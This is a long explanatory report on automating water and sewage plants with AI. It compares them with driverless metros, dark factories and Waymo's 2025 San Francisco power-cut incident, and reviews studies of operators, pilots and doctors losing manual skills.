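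Blowers use 30% to 40% of a sewage plant's electricity, so the whole plant would have saved roughly 11% to 15%. That is a large saving, but part of it may come from how inefficiently the plant ran its blowers before. SK ecoplant says plants mostly leave their blowers running hard because adjusting them day and night is difficult. A conventional controller that holds dissolved oxygen at a setpoint also turns the blowers down when the bacteria need less air. The trial compared AI with the plant's old practice, so it didn't measure how much AI adds to good conventional automation.

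Comparing results from different months could also favour either side, because warm water holds less oxygen but bacteria work faster in it. A fairer test would alternate between the AI and a well-tuned conventional controller every week or two for a year, or run them side by side on two identical treatment lines. The company would also need to publish the ammonia and nitrate levels in the discharge, since the easiest way to use less air is to treat the sewage less thoroughly. The savings were published without those measurements or a count of how often operators stepped in.

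The six-month trial is better evidence than a demonstration lasting a few days, because it was at least long enough for slow damage to the bacteria to appear and it ended during Korea's summer rains. In 2021 Seoul announced a larger plan to convert its four sewage works to automated treatment by 2030, with AI taking over analysis that people had done (Han, *Four Seoul Water Reclamation Centers to Implement Automated Sewage Treatment Systems*).

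### Language-model agents and sewer pumps

Language models could add the ability to use information that arrives as text, which Hwaseong's models lack. The November 2026 study *From Rule-based to Agentic* tested this in a computer simulation of a real city sewer network in eastern China. The network carries rain and sewage in the same pipes, so heavy rain can flood streets or push untreated sewage into rivers. Two pumping stations with seven pumps move the water. Under the present rules, a pump starts when the water in its tank reaches a set level.

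One language-model agent uses official weather warnings to estimate how much rain will fall, where and when. A second agent combines that estimate with readings from 13 points in the network, a description of the pipes and notes on how experienced operators run the pumps. It then recommends whether to start pumping early, and with which pumps. Fixed software waits until an hour before the forecast rain, then follows the advice only if rain is increasing or water levels are already high. If neither is true, the pumps keep running under the old rules.

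In simulations of ten storms from 2015 and 2016, the agents cut the combined volume of flooding and overflow in each storm by 69.1% to 90.6% compared with the old rules. The ten-storm total fell from about 1,166,000 cubic metres to 264,000. The smallest percentage cut came in the largest storm.

The researchers also tested model predictive control, in which software simulates the next half hour under many possible pump plans, takes the first step of the best one and then repeats the process. This method released about 172,000 cubic metres. The agents released about 50% more than that overall, and nearly twice as much as this method in each of the two largest storms.

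No city could have run that version of model predictive control, though. It had perfect rain forecasts and the water level at every point in the network. It also took more than 1,000 seconds to choose each step, when a new step was due every 600 seconds. Its results show roughly how well the pumps could have done, and the agents came fairly close to them with information that a city can get.

The old rules are a weak baseline for judging the agents because they don't take the weather into account, and the agents' main advantage was emptying the tanks before rain. An engineer could write a fixed rule that starts the pumps an hour before any official rain warning takes effect. That rule might provide much of the same benefit, but the researchers didn't test one.

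They also compared four language models, found no statistically significant difference between them, and concluded that careful instructions and a fixed workflow matter more than the choice of model. But the test covered only ten storms, too few to rule out a real difference. It also left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the researchers couldn't access, so it can't show how the strongest models would perform.

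When the researchers replaced terms in the instructions with synonyms, such as other words for the rainfall or the state of the sewers, and reran the simulations, every model's results changed. For the steadiest model, the standard deviation was 4.8% of the average result, which is small next to a 77% cut in overflow. But engineers don't expect a pump controller to behave differently because someone has reworded the manual, and a utility would have to repeat its tests whenever it edited the instructions.

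A larger gap is that all ten storms chosen came with official warnings, which the system depends on. In a cloudburst that forecasters missed, it would probably fall back on the old rules and do no better than them. A real trial would also include false alarms and a web page that failed to load during a storm.

### What nobody has shown yet

None of these projects has run a plant for a long period with nobody able to step in, and there is least evidence about the situations where people would matter most.

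Rare events are a problem for any model that learns from a plant's own history. A flood that happens on average once in 20 years has only about a 14% chance of appearing in a given three-year record. K-water could make such events more likely to appear in its data by pooling records from its 43 plants, although a dose that worked on one river may be wrong on another. A standard method for sorting raw water into types, such as Hwaseong's ten, puts every sample in the nearest type, even when it resembles none of them. After a chemical spill upstream, the software might apply the dose for heavy rain without any warning. Engineers can add an alarm for water that is too unlike anything in the records, but in a plant without staff, a person elsewhere or another system still has to decide what to do next.

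Simulation lets an AI practise events that a plant has never had. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) describes research that relied on simulation because nobody can experiment freely on a live water network. The software had to keep chlorine within safe limits across a network of pipes, where a dose added now may reach some homes hours later. A common form of reinforcement learning often learned useless behaviour. An evolutionary method, which keeps the best controllers from each round and varies them, worked better. Its best controllers could still fail in events that the simulator left out, such as a burst main or a mislabelled drum of chemicals.

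Tests of how AI handles failed sensors have been even less realistic. *Neuro-Agentic Control* used recorded data from a small test plant and altered the readings of a tank's water level in 15 trials. Its language-model system kept the predicted level below the danger mark in five trials, while two older kinds of neural network did so in four and two. The language-model system carried out no action that its checks classed as physically invalid. It used a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

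The way the test awarded credit is a bigger concern than the system's score. Some of the altered readings represented a faulty sensor, not a tank that was filling up, yet the system earned credit for draining the tank until the prediction looked safe. Glassford's dosing control made the same kind of mistake. A useful test would give credit for rejecting the faulty reading, for instance by comparing the level with the flow in and out of the tank.

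People still do the physical repairs in every project described here, although K-water's vibration sensors can already detect a worn bearing or a misaligned shaft. A travelling crew could do the repairs, as long as the plant stayed safe until they arrived.

The most useful missing evidence is a long record of every human intervention. K-water's plants have run under AI for about two years without any widely reported disaster, but operators were there the whole time. The AI may have made no serious mistakes, or operators may have corrected its mistakes before the water left the plant.

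If the plants in a trial run for a total of *n* years without a dangerous failure, a standard rule of thumb gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n* a year. To show that dangerous failures happen less than once in ten years, a single plant would have to run for 30 years without one. K-water's 43 plants could accumulate 30 years of operation in about eight months, though a trial should last at least a full year to cover every season. Showing a rate below once in 100 years would take them about seven years. These periods would need to be somewhat longer because the plants use similar software and share the same weather.

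K-water could start while its plants are still staffed, by asking operators to record each time they override the AI and why. It could then simulate what would have happened without each override, to estimate which ones prevented a failure and which made things worse. The results would supply real numbers for the earlier calculation about standby operators. After that, K-water could run a few plants for a year with staff on site who act only when an interlock trips or the AI requests help.

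## What automated factories and driverless trains show

Metro trains have carried passengers without drivers since the early 1980s, and robotaxis now do the same on ordinary city streets. Some factory owners say their plants run without people. All of these have gone further than any waterworks in replacing human operators, and the way they handle failures is more relevant to water than their routine performance.

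### Two valves on a distillation column

The chemical company ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in Yokkaichi, Japan. One step uses a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. The column works well only if the liquid inside stays near a target level, and changes in the weather disturb that level. The plant's conventional automation could not adjust two key valves well enough, so operators moved them by hand.

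In 2020 the company began a trial with Yokogawa, which had developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm first learned on a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its proposed valve settings by hand before engineers let it move the valves directly. It controlled them for 35 days from 17 January 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that a revised version took over in April and that ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after it had run for almost a year.

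Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* (2025 or earlier) describes the controller as an everyday part of the plant and credits it with cutting steam use by 40%. That figure comes from the supplier, but the comparison is fairer than in the SK ecoplant sewage trial because the plant's engineers had already tried and failed to control these valves by conventional methods. One of the plant's staff also says the controller is 100% reliable, but a few years of operation on one column is too little evidence to establish that.

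The operators remained and could override the AI controller, but they were unsure when to do so. During the 35 days, several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could at least see whether it was working, since its job is to keep the level within 5% of its target.

If the AI fails, staff can switch it off and return to the ordinary control system, and separate safety equipment protects the plant throughout. But the ordinary system never managed these two valves, so staff would have to move them by hand again. The operators in 2022 had done that for years, while a recruit who joined in 2024 may hardly have done it at all.

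### Lights-out factories

In 1985 General Motors chairman Roger Smith planned a "lights-out" factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that would run without people, according to an Economist article quoted in Naked Capitalism's *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* (2026). Forty years later, the best-known claims come from China. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* reports that Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, says its smartphone factory has 11 production lines with "100% of the key processes" automated.

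The word "key" doesn't rule out a large staff. People have to maintain the robots, deal with jams and write the software, which Xiaomi says it developed itself. Companies that announce dark factories rarely publish how many of these staff they have, so outsiders can't tell whether the jobs have disappeared or moved elsewhere. In a December 2025 news agency report carried by SpaceDaily, an engineering professor in Shanghai says Xiaomi's plant can make phones without humans, while a manufacturer says automation mainly assists people. The report also describes workers assembling the computing units in a closed-off room at a factory that makes driverless vehicles.

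The motive for automating factories is similar to the one in water. Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026), from a consultancy that advises manufacturers, projects that by 2050 the working-age population will shrink by 18% in Europe and 24% in China. The firm expects factories to automate step by step.

A factory can deal with faults more easily than a waterworks because it can stop the line and lose only output, and it can test a phone before selling it. Treated water may reach homes within hours, but the standard laboratory test for coliform bacteria takes about a day. A town could test its water before supplying it by building three tanks that each hold a day's water, with one filling, one waiting for its test result and one supplying the town. The plant in the earlier chlorine example would need 30,000 cubic metres of storage, which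 few small towns could afford.

### Driverless metros

Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4. At grade 4, a train can run with no staff on board. London's Docklands Light Railway is grade 3 because an attendant on each train closes the doors. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports that grade 4 metro lines totalled 1,686 kilometres in 2023, or 9% of the length of all metro routes. RATP Dev, which runs metros around the world, puts the present total at more than 2,300 kilometres, according to Railway Pro's *Study*.

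A metro is unusually easy to automate. The trains have their own track, usually in a tunnel or behind a fence, and a central system monitors where each one is. The system needs to control little more than each train's speed, stopping point and doors. Fixed rules can do this, so most driverless lines are a precedent for conventional automation and have little to do with learned models.

Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015) collected data on 23 metro lines through questionnaires and interviews for *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*. The automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour, or one about every 86 seconds. Limited data suggested that they were also more reliable. But automated lines tend to be newer, and new track and trains break down less often with or without a driver. Cohen and colleagues wanted larger data sets before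 drawing statistical conclusions.

Driverless metros still have staff. Community of Metros, a benchmarking group for metro operators, found that some lines able to run unattended still put an attendant on every train, partly for customer service. Lines without attendants generally have controllers who watch the line and talk to passengers over an intercom. They also have roaming staff who can reach a stranded train and lead people out or drive it away by hand. A few people can therefore cover many trains and still take over, much as a shared standby team would for many small waterworks.

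Serious accidents on driverless lines seem rare, although a proper comparison would need injury rates for similar lines with drivers. In Yokohama in June 2019, a broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and a driverless train ran backwards into the buffers, injuring 14 people. In Kuala Lumpur in May 2021, an empty train being driven manually hit an automatic train, injuring more than 200 people. Investigators blamed the driver, who had gone the wrong way. Falling back on manual control has its own risks, especially near equipment that is still running automatically.

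### Why a train can stop and a water supply cannot

A safe stopped state is a condition that a system can reach by itself and stay in, without harming anyone, until help arrives. Most of the danger from a moving train comes from its speed, which braking removes. Engineers design train brakes to grip when the power or the control signal fails, so the train stops even if the controller fails completely. People on the platforms can take a bus, and passengers on the train can usually wait an hour. They can't stay in a hot tunnel for ever, which is why the roaming staff matter.

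A waterworks can stop its pumps just as safely, but the town may then run out of water. A town that uses 10,000 cubic metres a day and has 5,000 in its tanks has about 12 hours of water at average demand, and less if a large fire breaks out. Once the tanks are empty, the pressure in the pipes drops, dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks, and firefighters lose their hydrants. Even after the plant restarts, the utility has to flush and test the pipes before it can call the water safe.

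A sewage works has even less time because its inflow never stops. A works that receives 10,000 cubic metres a day and has 2,500 cubic metres of empty holding tank could stop for six hours in dry weather before untreated sewage went into the river. If a storm tripled the flow, it could stop for two hours.

The machines at a waterworks or sewage works can therefore be stopped safely, but the town can safely go without them for only a limited time. How long depends on the size of the tanks, and a person or another system has to restart the plant before that time runs out.

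### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis appear to be able to stop as safely as trains. A car that can't work out what to do stops and sends a person a request for advice. On the evening of 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars needed that advice.

A fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights began failing around noon. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car may go. Waymo set up these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours, according to the company's filing to California's public utilities regulator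 (Waymo, 2026).

At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual level. Remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited for an answer at junctions where the traffic lights were out, which added to the traffic jams the failed lights had caused. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or sending them back to their depots.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's remote staff respond to requests but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that the car's software may reject their advice. Some staff in the United States could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but the company had never done this outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

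Waymo also had few staff to answer its cars' requests. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough on a normal day but too few when many cars need help at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each car normally sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer. About 50 of the 70 staff are then busy at any time, and hardly any car waits. If 800 cars in a blackout all send a request within a few minutes, the other 2,200 cars still occupy about 37 staff, and the remaining 33 need about 24 minutes to clear the queue.

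About half of Waymo's remote helpers work in the Philippines, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, and a San Francisco city legislator later attacked the company for it. Distance probably contributed little to the delays, because the cars were waiting for minutes, while signals typically take about a quarter of a second to reach staff abroad, a tenth of a second longer than to reach staff in the United States.

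Press and city accounts disagree with Waymo about how many robotaxis stalled. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport planning agency (SFCTA), puts the number at more than 1,500, but Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The larger figure seems to come from Waymo's count of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, just under two per car. Some of those stops were ordinary traffic delays, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining 64 or so, people had to move the car.

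At least three robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's line for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if software and staff deal with each car separately.

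Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into difficulty. This seems right, because each car did roughly what its designers intended, as the dosing control did at Glassford, and the harm came from hundreds of cautious stops in the same streets.

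### After the power cut

Waymo set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. An update like this reaches the whole fleet at once, which is impossible when retraining human drivers. At a city hearing in March 2026 the company apologised but would not say how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies.

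The state then imposed some of what the city wanted. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, to direct their cars out of it within two minutes. The state can also limit a company's fleet size, or restrict where and in what weather its cars may run.

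Robotaxis stalled among crowds of more than 100,000 at the Fourth of July fireworks, and some reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. The same month, California temporarily banned Waymo's cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade.

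ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its Bay Area service five days after the flooding, before forecast storms and very high tides arrived. The decision was sensible and close to what Koopman had recommended. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel anyway, and those who had to go could use another car.

Waymo's cars appear to be very safe on ordinary days. By the company's own figures, they have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. Similarly, a utility could have an AI that doses chemicals better than its operators every ordinary day of the year and still be unprepared for an evening when 20 plants call the same standby team.

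### Four conditions, and how water measures up

Machines have run with few people nearby under four conditions. Their surroundings were closed, so little could enter that the designers had not planned for. The machines were safe when stopped, they faced few kinds of situation, and there was spare capacity to cover a failure.

| Condition | Driverless metro | Robotaxis | Drinking water | Sewage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
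| Closed surroundings | Yes, its own track | No, public streets | Mostly for a deep well, no for a river | No, drains take whatever arrives |
| Safe stopped state | Yes, until staff arrive | For one car, less so for hundreds | Until the tanks run dry | For a few hours at most |
| Few situations | Yes | No | Yes for a deep well, no for a river | No, storms and spills vary widely |
| Spare capacity | Other trains, buses | Other cars | Stored water, sometimes a second source | Usually little |

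Supplying drinking water from a deep, protected well comes closest to running a driverless metro. The water hardly changes from month to month, the treatment may be little more than chlorination, and a full tank gives a crew time to arrive if something fails. Illinois already lets some groundwater plants restart without a person. But a utility has to check that contamination can't get into its well, as it did at Walkerton's Well 5.

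River water fails two of the conditions, since a storm can change it within hours and a spill upstream can bring something the plant has never treated. The owner can partly make up for this by spending money. At the Dutch plants that ran unattended at night, spare equipment and protected sources probably did as much for safety as the controllers. A utility that wants to run a river plant with fewer people might benefit more from a bigger treated-water tank than from a better model.

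Sewage systems do badly on all four. They are under the most strain during storms, when a metro can close its stations and a taxi company can keep its cars in the depot, but sewage systems have to keep running. Better AI would help with the variety of situations, but a sewage works with no holding tank would still need an AI or a person that can keep it running through almost any fault.

The comparison fits small water systems best, because most of those in the United States use groundwater. The staffing argument for automation is also strongest for these systems. A village with a protected well could reasonably run it like a driverless metro, with automatic shutdown, a day or two of stored water and a shared crew within reach. Its sewage works would need more caution, even if the same crew looked after both.

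## Do operators lose the ability to run a plant by hand?

A shared crew can protect a village only if its members can still run the plant by hand when they arrive. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether experienced water operators can still run their own plant by hand some years after automation took over. The closest evidence comes from a simulated plant, and the rest comes from airlines, hospitals and classrooms.

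Deskilling can mean any of three losses. A trained operator can get rusty. A recruit who arrives after the AI may never learn the skill. An organisation can also lose knowledge while it still employs capable people, for instance when its written procedures describe pumps it has since replaced. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats rust as the most visible kind of skill loss and the simplest to cure, since the person once performed well and can go back to practising. A manager may not notice that a recruit never learned the skill, because there is no earlier performance to compare against.

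### Starting up a simulated plant

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, use WaTrSim, a computer simulation of a wastewater plant, to study how people lose skills they don't practise. Participants start the plant by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order and at the right time. For example, they must wait until one tank holds 200 litres before opening the next valve. The basic start-up has 13 steps and a three-minute limit. The score is the number of litres of purified gas the plant produces.

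For *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018), Frank and Kluge taught the start-up to 240 engineering students who had never seen it. Training took two hours and ended with four attempts without the manual. Two weeks later the students tried again from memory. The first experiment used the basic sequence, the second added steps that depended on a temperature, and the third added a tank that students had to control at the same time.

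Students who did nothing to refresh their skills in the two weeks after training lost most of what they had learned. Their average output fell from 337 litres to 83 in the first experiment, from 396 to 19 in the second and from 490 to 44 in the third. These figures exaggerate the loss, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best training attempt with the first attempt two weeks later. Output is also a harsh measure, since a student who hesitates early may run out of time and produce nothing. The share of possible mistakes that students made, a less harsh measure, rose from 11% to 53% in the first experiment.

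Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, made a fairer comparison by measuring retest results against the last training attempt. Among 76 students, the results of those without a refresher fell from about 359 litres to 138, while the results of those who had a half-hour practice session one week after training fell from about 351 to 267. The difference had disappeared by the third attempt of the retest. Each attempt lasted at most three minutes, so the students without a refresher caught up in under ten minutes.

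Kluge and colleagues also tested everyone's knowledge of the plant, and the students without a refresher did about as well as the others. A written licence exam might likewise pass an operator who could no longer start the plant. But the students took the test after five start-ups, which may have revived their memories.

Before the retest, half of the students had to give a mock job interview and do mental arithmetic in front of a stern panel. The stress did not clearly reduce their output, but they more often forgot to report a tank level, which they had to do every 50 seconds. Students who had practised made all three reports when they were not put under stress, but an average of only 2.4 when they were. An operator in an emergency might similarly get the pumps going but forget to check the chlorine.

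It is uncertain how much of this applies to a real plant. Operators have years of experience where the students had two hours, and Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review by its researchers, reports that people with more experience tend to keep a complex skill for longer. Operators also have written procedures to follow and usually hours, not minutes, to restart. But they may go ten years without running the plant by hand, while the students went two weeks. The quick relearning is probably the safer finding to apply to real plants. Operators can make a few clumsy attempts while a town's water tank is full, but they may not have time for them at a sewage works in a storm.

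### Airline pilots without the computer

Manual skill seems to last much longer. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* followed beginners trained to stitch under a microscope. After a year they had kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, although the second figure is very uncertain. Airline pilots also keep their manual skills, but they show a weakness that matters more for water.

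Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off the automation in stages. Only two said they at least sometimes practised flying with all the aids off, but the group did it fairly well. With the aids off, the pilots strayed from their assigned speed on the way to the airport in 15% of cases, compared with 8% with the autopilot on, and left their course once in 48 cases.

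The pilots did much worse when they also had to work out where the aircraft was and what to do next, tasks a computer normally handles. All but one could still tune in the old radio beacons. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no significant navigation error.

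Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots three false instrument readings, with the usual warnings disabled. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed enough to set off the stall warning. Pilots who had sometimes practised odd readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect such training covers only a few familiar failures.

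The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of the mistakes may not have been caused by a lack of practice. But a 1971 experiment, in which pilots stopped flying for four months, gave a similar result. Their handling of the aircraft held up, but they got worse at remembering procedures and tracking the aircraft's position.

Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are, rely on it and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". An operator running a river-water plant by hand needs a similar picture. Suppose the plant treats 10,000 cubic metres a day and its mixing and settling tanks hold 1,250. Water that gets a new coagulant dose at noon then leaves the settling tank at about three o'clock. An operator who has lost track of this delay may raise the dose at noon,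 see no improvement at one, raise it again, and find by late afternoon that the dose is far too high.

AI would take over this part of the job, while sampling and repairs would keep staff in practice at manual work. A drill that only checks whether someone can switch each pump to manual would therefore test the skill least likely to fade. A better drill would make operators choose the dose, predict the tank level two hours ahead and decide whether to believe a strange reading. Glassford's operator, like the pilots with the bad altimeter, knew something was wrong but didn't work out what it meant.

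Water operators have more time than pilots, so they can read a procedure, take a sample or phone a colleague. But pilots get regular refresher training, which is well established in aviation and shipping. According to *What should I do now?*, a study of such training in the chemical industry, that industry has no comparable standard. Water utilities probably don't have one either.

### Doctors who had an AI helper

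The most widely reported evidence specific to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

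Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more people from the waiting list. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the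 average number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced ones did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. This is hard to explain by lost skill, which should not show up while the AI is helping. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI, although the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be chance.

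A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found that using AI had no lasting effect on how well doctors detected polyps without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but once it was removed they did about as well as before, after adjustment for differences between patients.

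The Norwegian results are consistent with a small loss among experienced doctors, but probably not one as large as the Polish estimate. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the other Norwegian researchers suggest that the two findings may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were working with and without AI in the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing their skill, and the effect may fade once they stop using AI.

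*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss in medicine in only one study, the Polish one.

The colonoscopy evidence is most relevant to the lowest rung of the ladder, where AI advises. The doctors still held the instrument and looked at every image, and the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Plant operators who enter every dose themselves are in a similar position and may lose little skill. Operators at a plant where AI has chosen every dose for five years are more like the pilots, who had all trained on the beacons early in their careers but none of whom had kept practising.

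### People who learn with AI from the start

In the long run, skill loss among experienced operators matters less than whether recruits learn to run a plant by hand, because every experienced operator eventually retires. Most studies of learning with AI concern schoolwork, programming and puzzles, and their results depend heavily on whether the learner still has to think.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with a chatbot that would supply answers scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in an exam taken without it. Others used an AI tutor that made them work on the problem. They scored 127% higher in practice, and their exam results did not suffer. Tsipursky also mentions a field study in which inexperienced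 employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI.

Experiments from 2026 mostly link AI help to weaker performance without it. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers randomly given AI help mastered an unfamiliar software library less well, and Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner and did worse alone after brief help with mathematics or reading. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises both studies and cautions that neither establishes a lasting loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but weaker puzzle-solvers may have asked more often, so the help may not be the whole cause.

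None of these studies followed people through two or three years of learning a trade, so they can't show how an AI-run waterworks would affect its recruits' learning. But the same mechanism should apply. A recruit who watches the AI pick the right coagulant dose through 20 storms is in the same position as the students whose chatbot gave them the answers. Dose-setting may also be harder to learn by watching than mathematics, because the screen seldom shows the reasons for a dose. K-water has had to commission an assistant to explain its AI's choices even to experienced operators.

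A plant's managers might not notice for years that operators are losing the ability to run it by hand. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the usual data on AI at work show how people use the skills they already have far better than whether new people are acquiring them. A utility that reports 15 certified operators and excellent water every month could have ten who learned the job before the AI arrived and five who could not manage without it. It would report the same figures if only five had learned before the AI and ten could not manage without it.

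### What an organisation forgets

There are no direct studies of organisations forgetting how to run a plant, so the argument has to rest on how plants work. Some of what a crew needs to run a plant by hand belongs to no single person, such as up-to-date procedures, labels that match the valves, keys to the hand controls, and a list of who can come in at night. Nobody uses these while the computer is running, so mistakes in them go unnoticed.

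As an invented example, suppose the written procedure for a manual start-up has 13 steps, as in WaTrSim, and each step has a 3% chance each year of becoming wrong because somebody has replaced a pump or moved a valve. The chance that the whole procedure is still correct is about 67% after one year, 14% after five and 2% after ten. An experienced operator would notice most of the errors and work round them, but a recruit following the procedure might not.

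A yearly drill would catch errors such as an out-of-date drawing while there were only one or two of them, even if the operators needed no practice. It would have to use the real plant, because a simulator might contain the same error. Bainbridge's concern that plants were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand applies here too, since those staff remembered the corrections.

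### What keeps the skill, and what it costs in hours

Every remedy takes staff time, which is the main obstacle for most utilities. The estimates below assume a crew of 15 on twelve-hour shifts and the median wage of about $29 an hour, before benefits. The trainee's figures use the $20 starting wage at the Virginia plant described earlier. The intervals are illustrative, because nobody has established the right ones for water.

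| Remedy | Hours a year for each person | Extra wages a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of practice every month | 6 | $2,600 for the crew |
| Two eight-hour days on a simulator | 16 | $6,900 for the crew, plus the simulator |
| One hour of hand-running in every shift | About 170, shared with others on duty | None, but the AI's savings stop for that hour |
| Choosing a dose before seeing the AI's, five minutes a shift | About 14 | None |
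| An hour a day with an AI tutor in a recruit's first year | About 230 | $4,600 for each recruit |

The best evidence for short refreshers comes from the WaTrSim experiments. Frank and Kluge compared three kinds, each lasting about half an hour. One group practised the start-up with the manual. Another made a single attempt after being told that a small town's water depended on it. The third did computer exercises, such as ordering the steps and finding errors in a faulty sequence. All three refreshers reduced mistakes in the pooled results, and practice reduced them most. In the experiment with the temperature-dependent steps, students who had done only the exercises produced less than one litre on average, so a classroom refresher is a poor substitute for practice.

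It is unclear how often operators need to practise running the plant by hand. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* found that students' practical scores in reviving newborn babies had fallen within two months. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* reports that some medical skills lasted 14 months, while others had declined by six months. A utility could find its own interval by testing a few operators without warning three, six and twelve months after they practise.

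Even a short refresher could decide whether a standby operator is worth having. In the earlier example, which used invented failure rates, the operator made the plant safer only if their chance of rescuing it from a fault was above 0.3, and a practised operator started at 0.5. If that chance fell in proportion to the output of Kluge's students, it would be about 0.2 without a refresher and nearly 0.4 with one. Real operators won't match the students so closely, but the example shows how an operator who misses half an hour's practice could make the plant more dangerous instead of safer.

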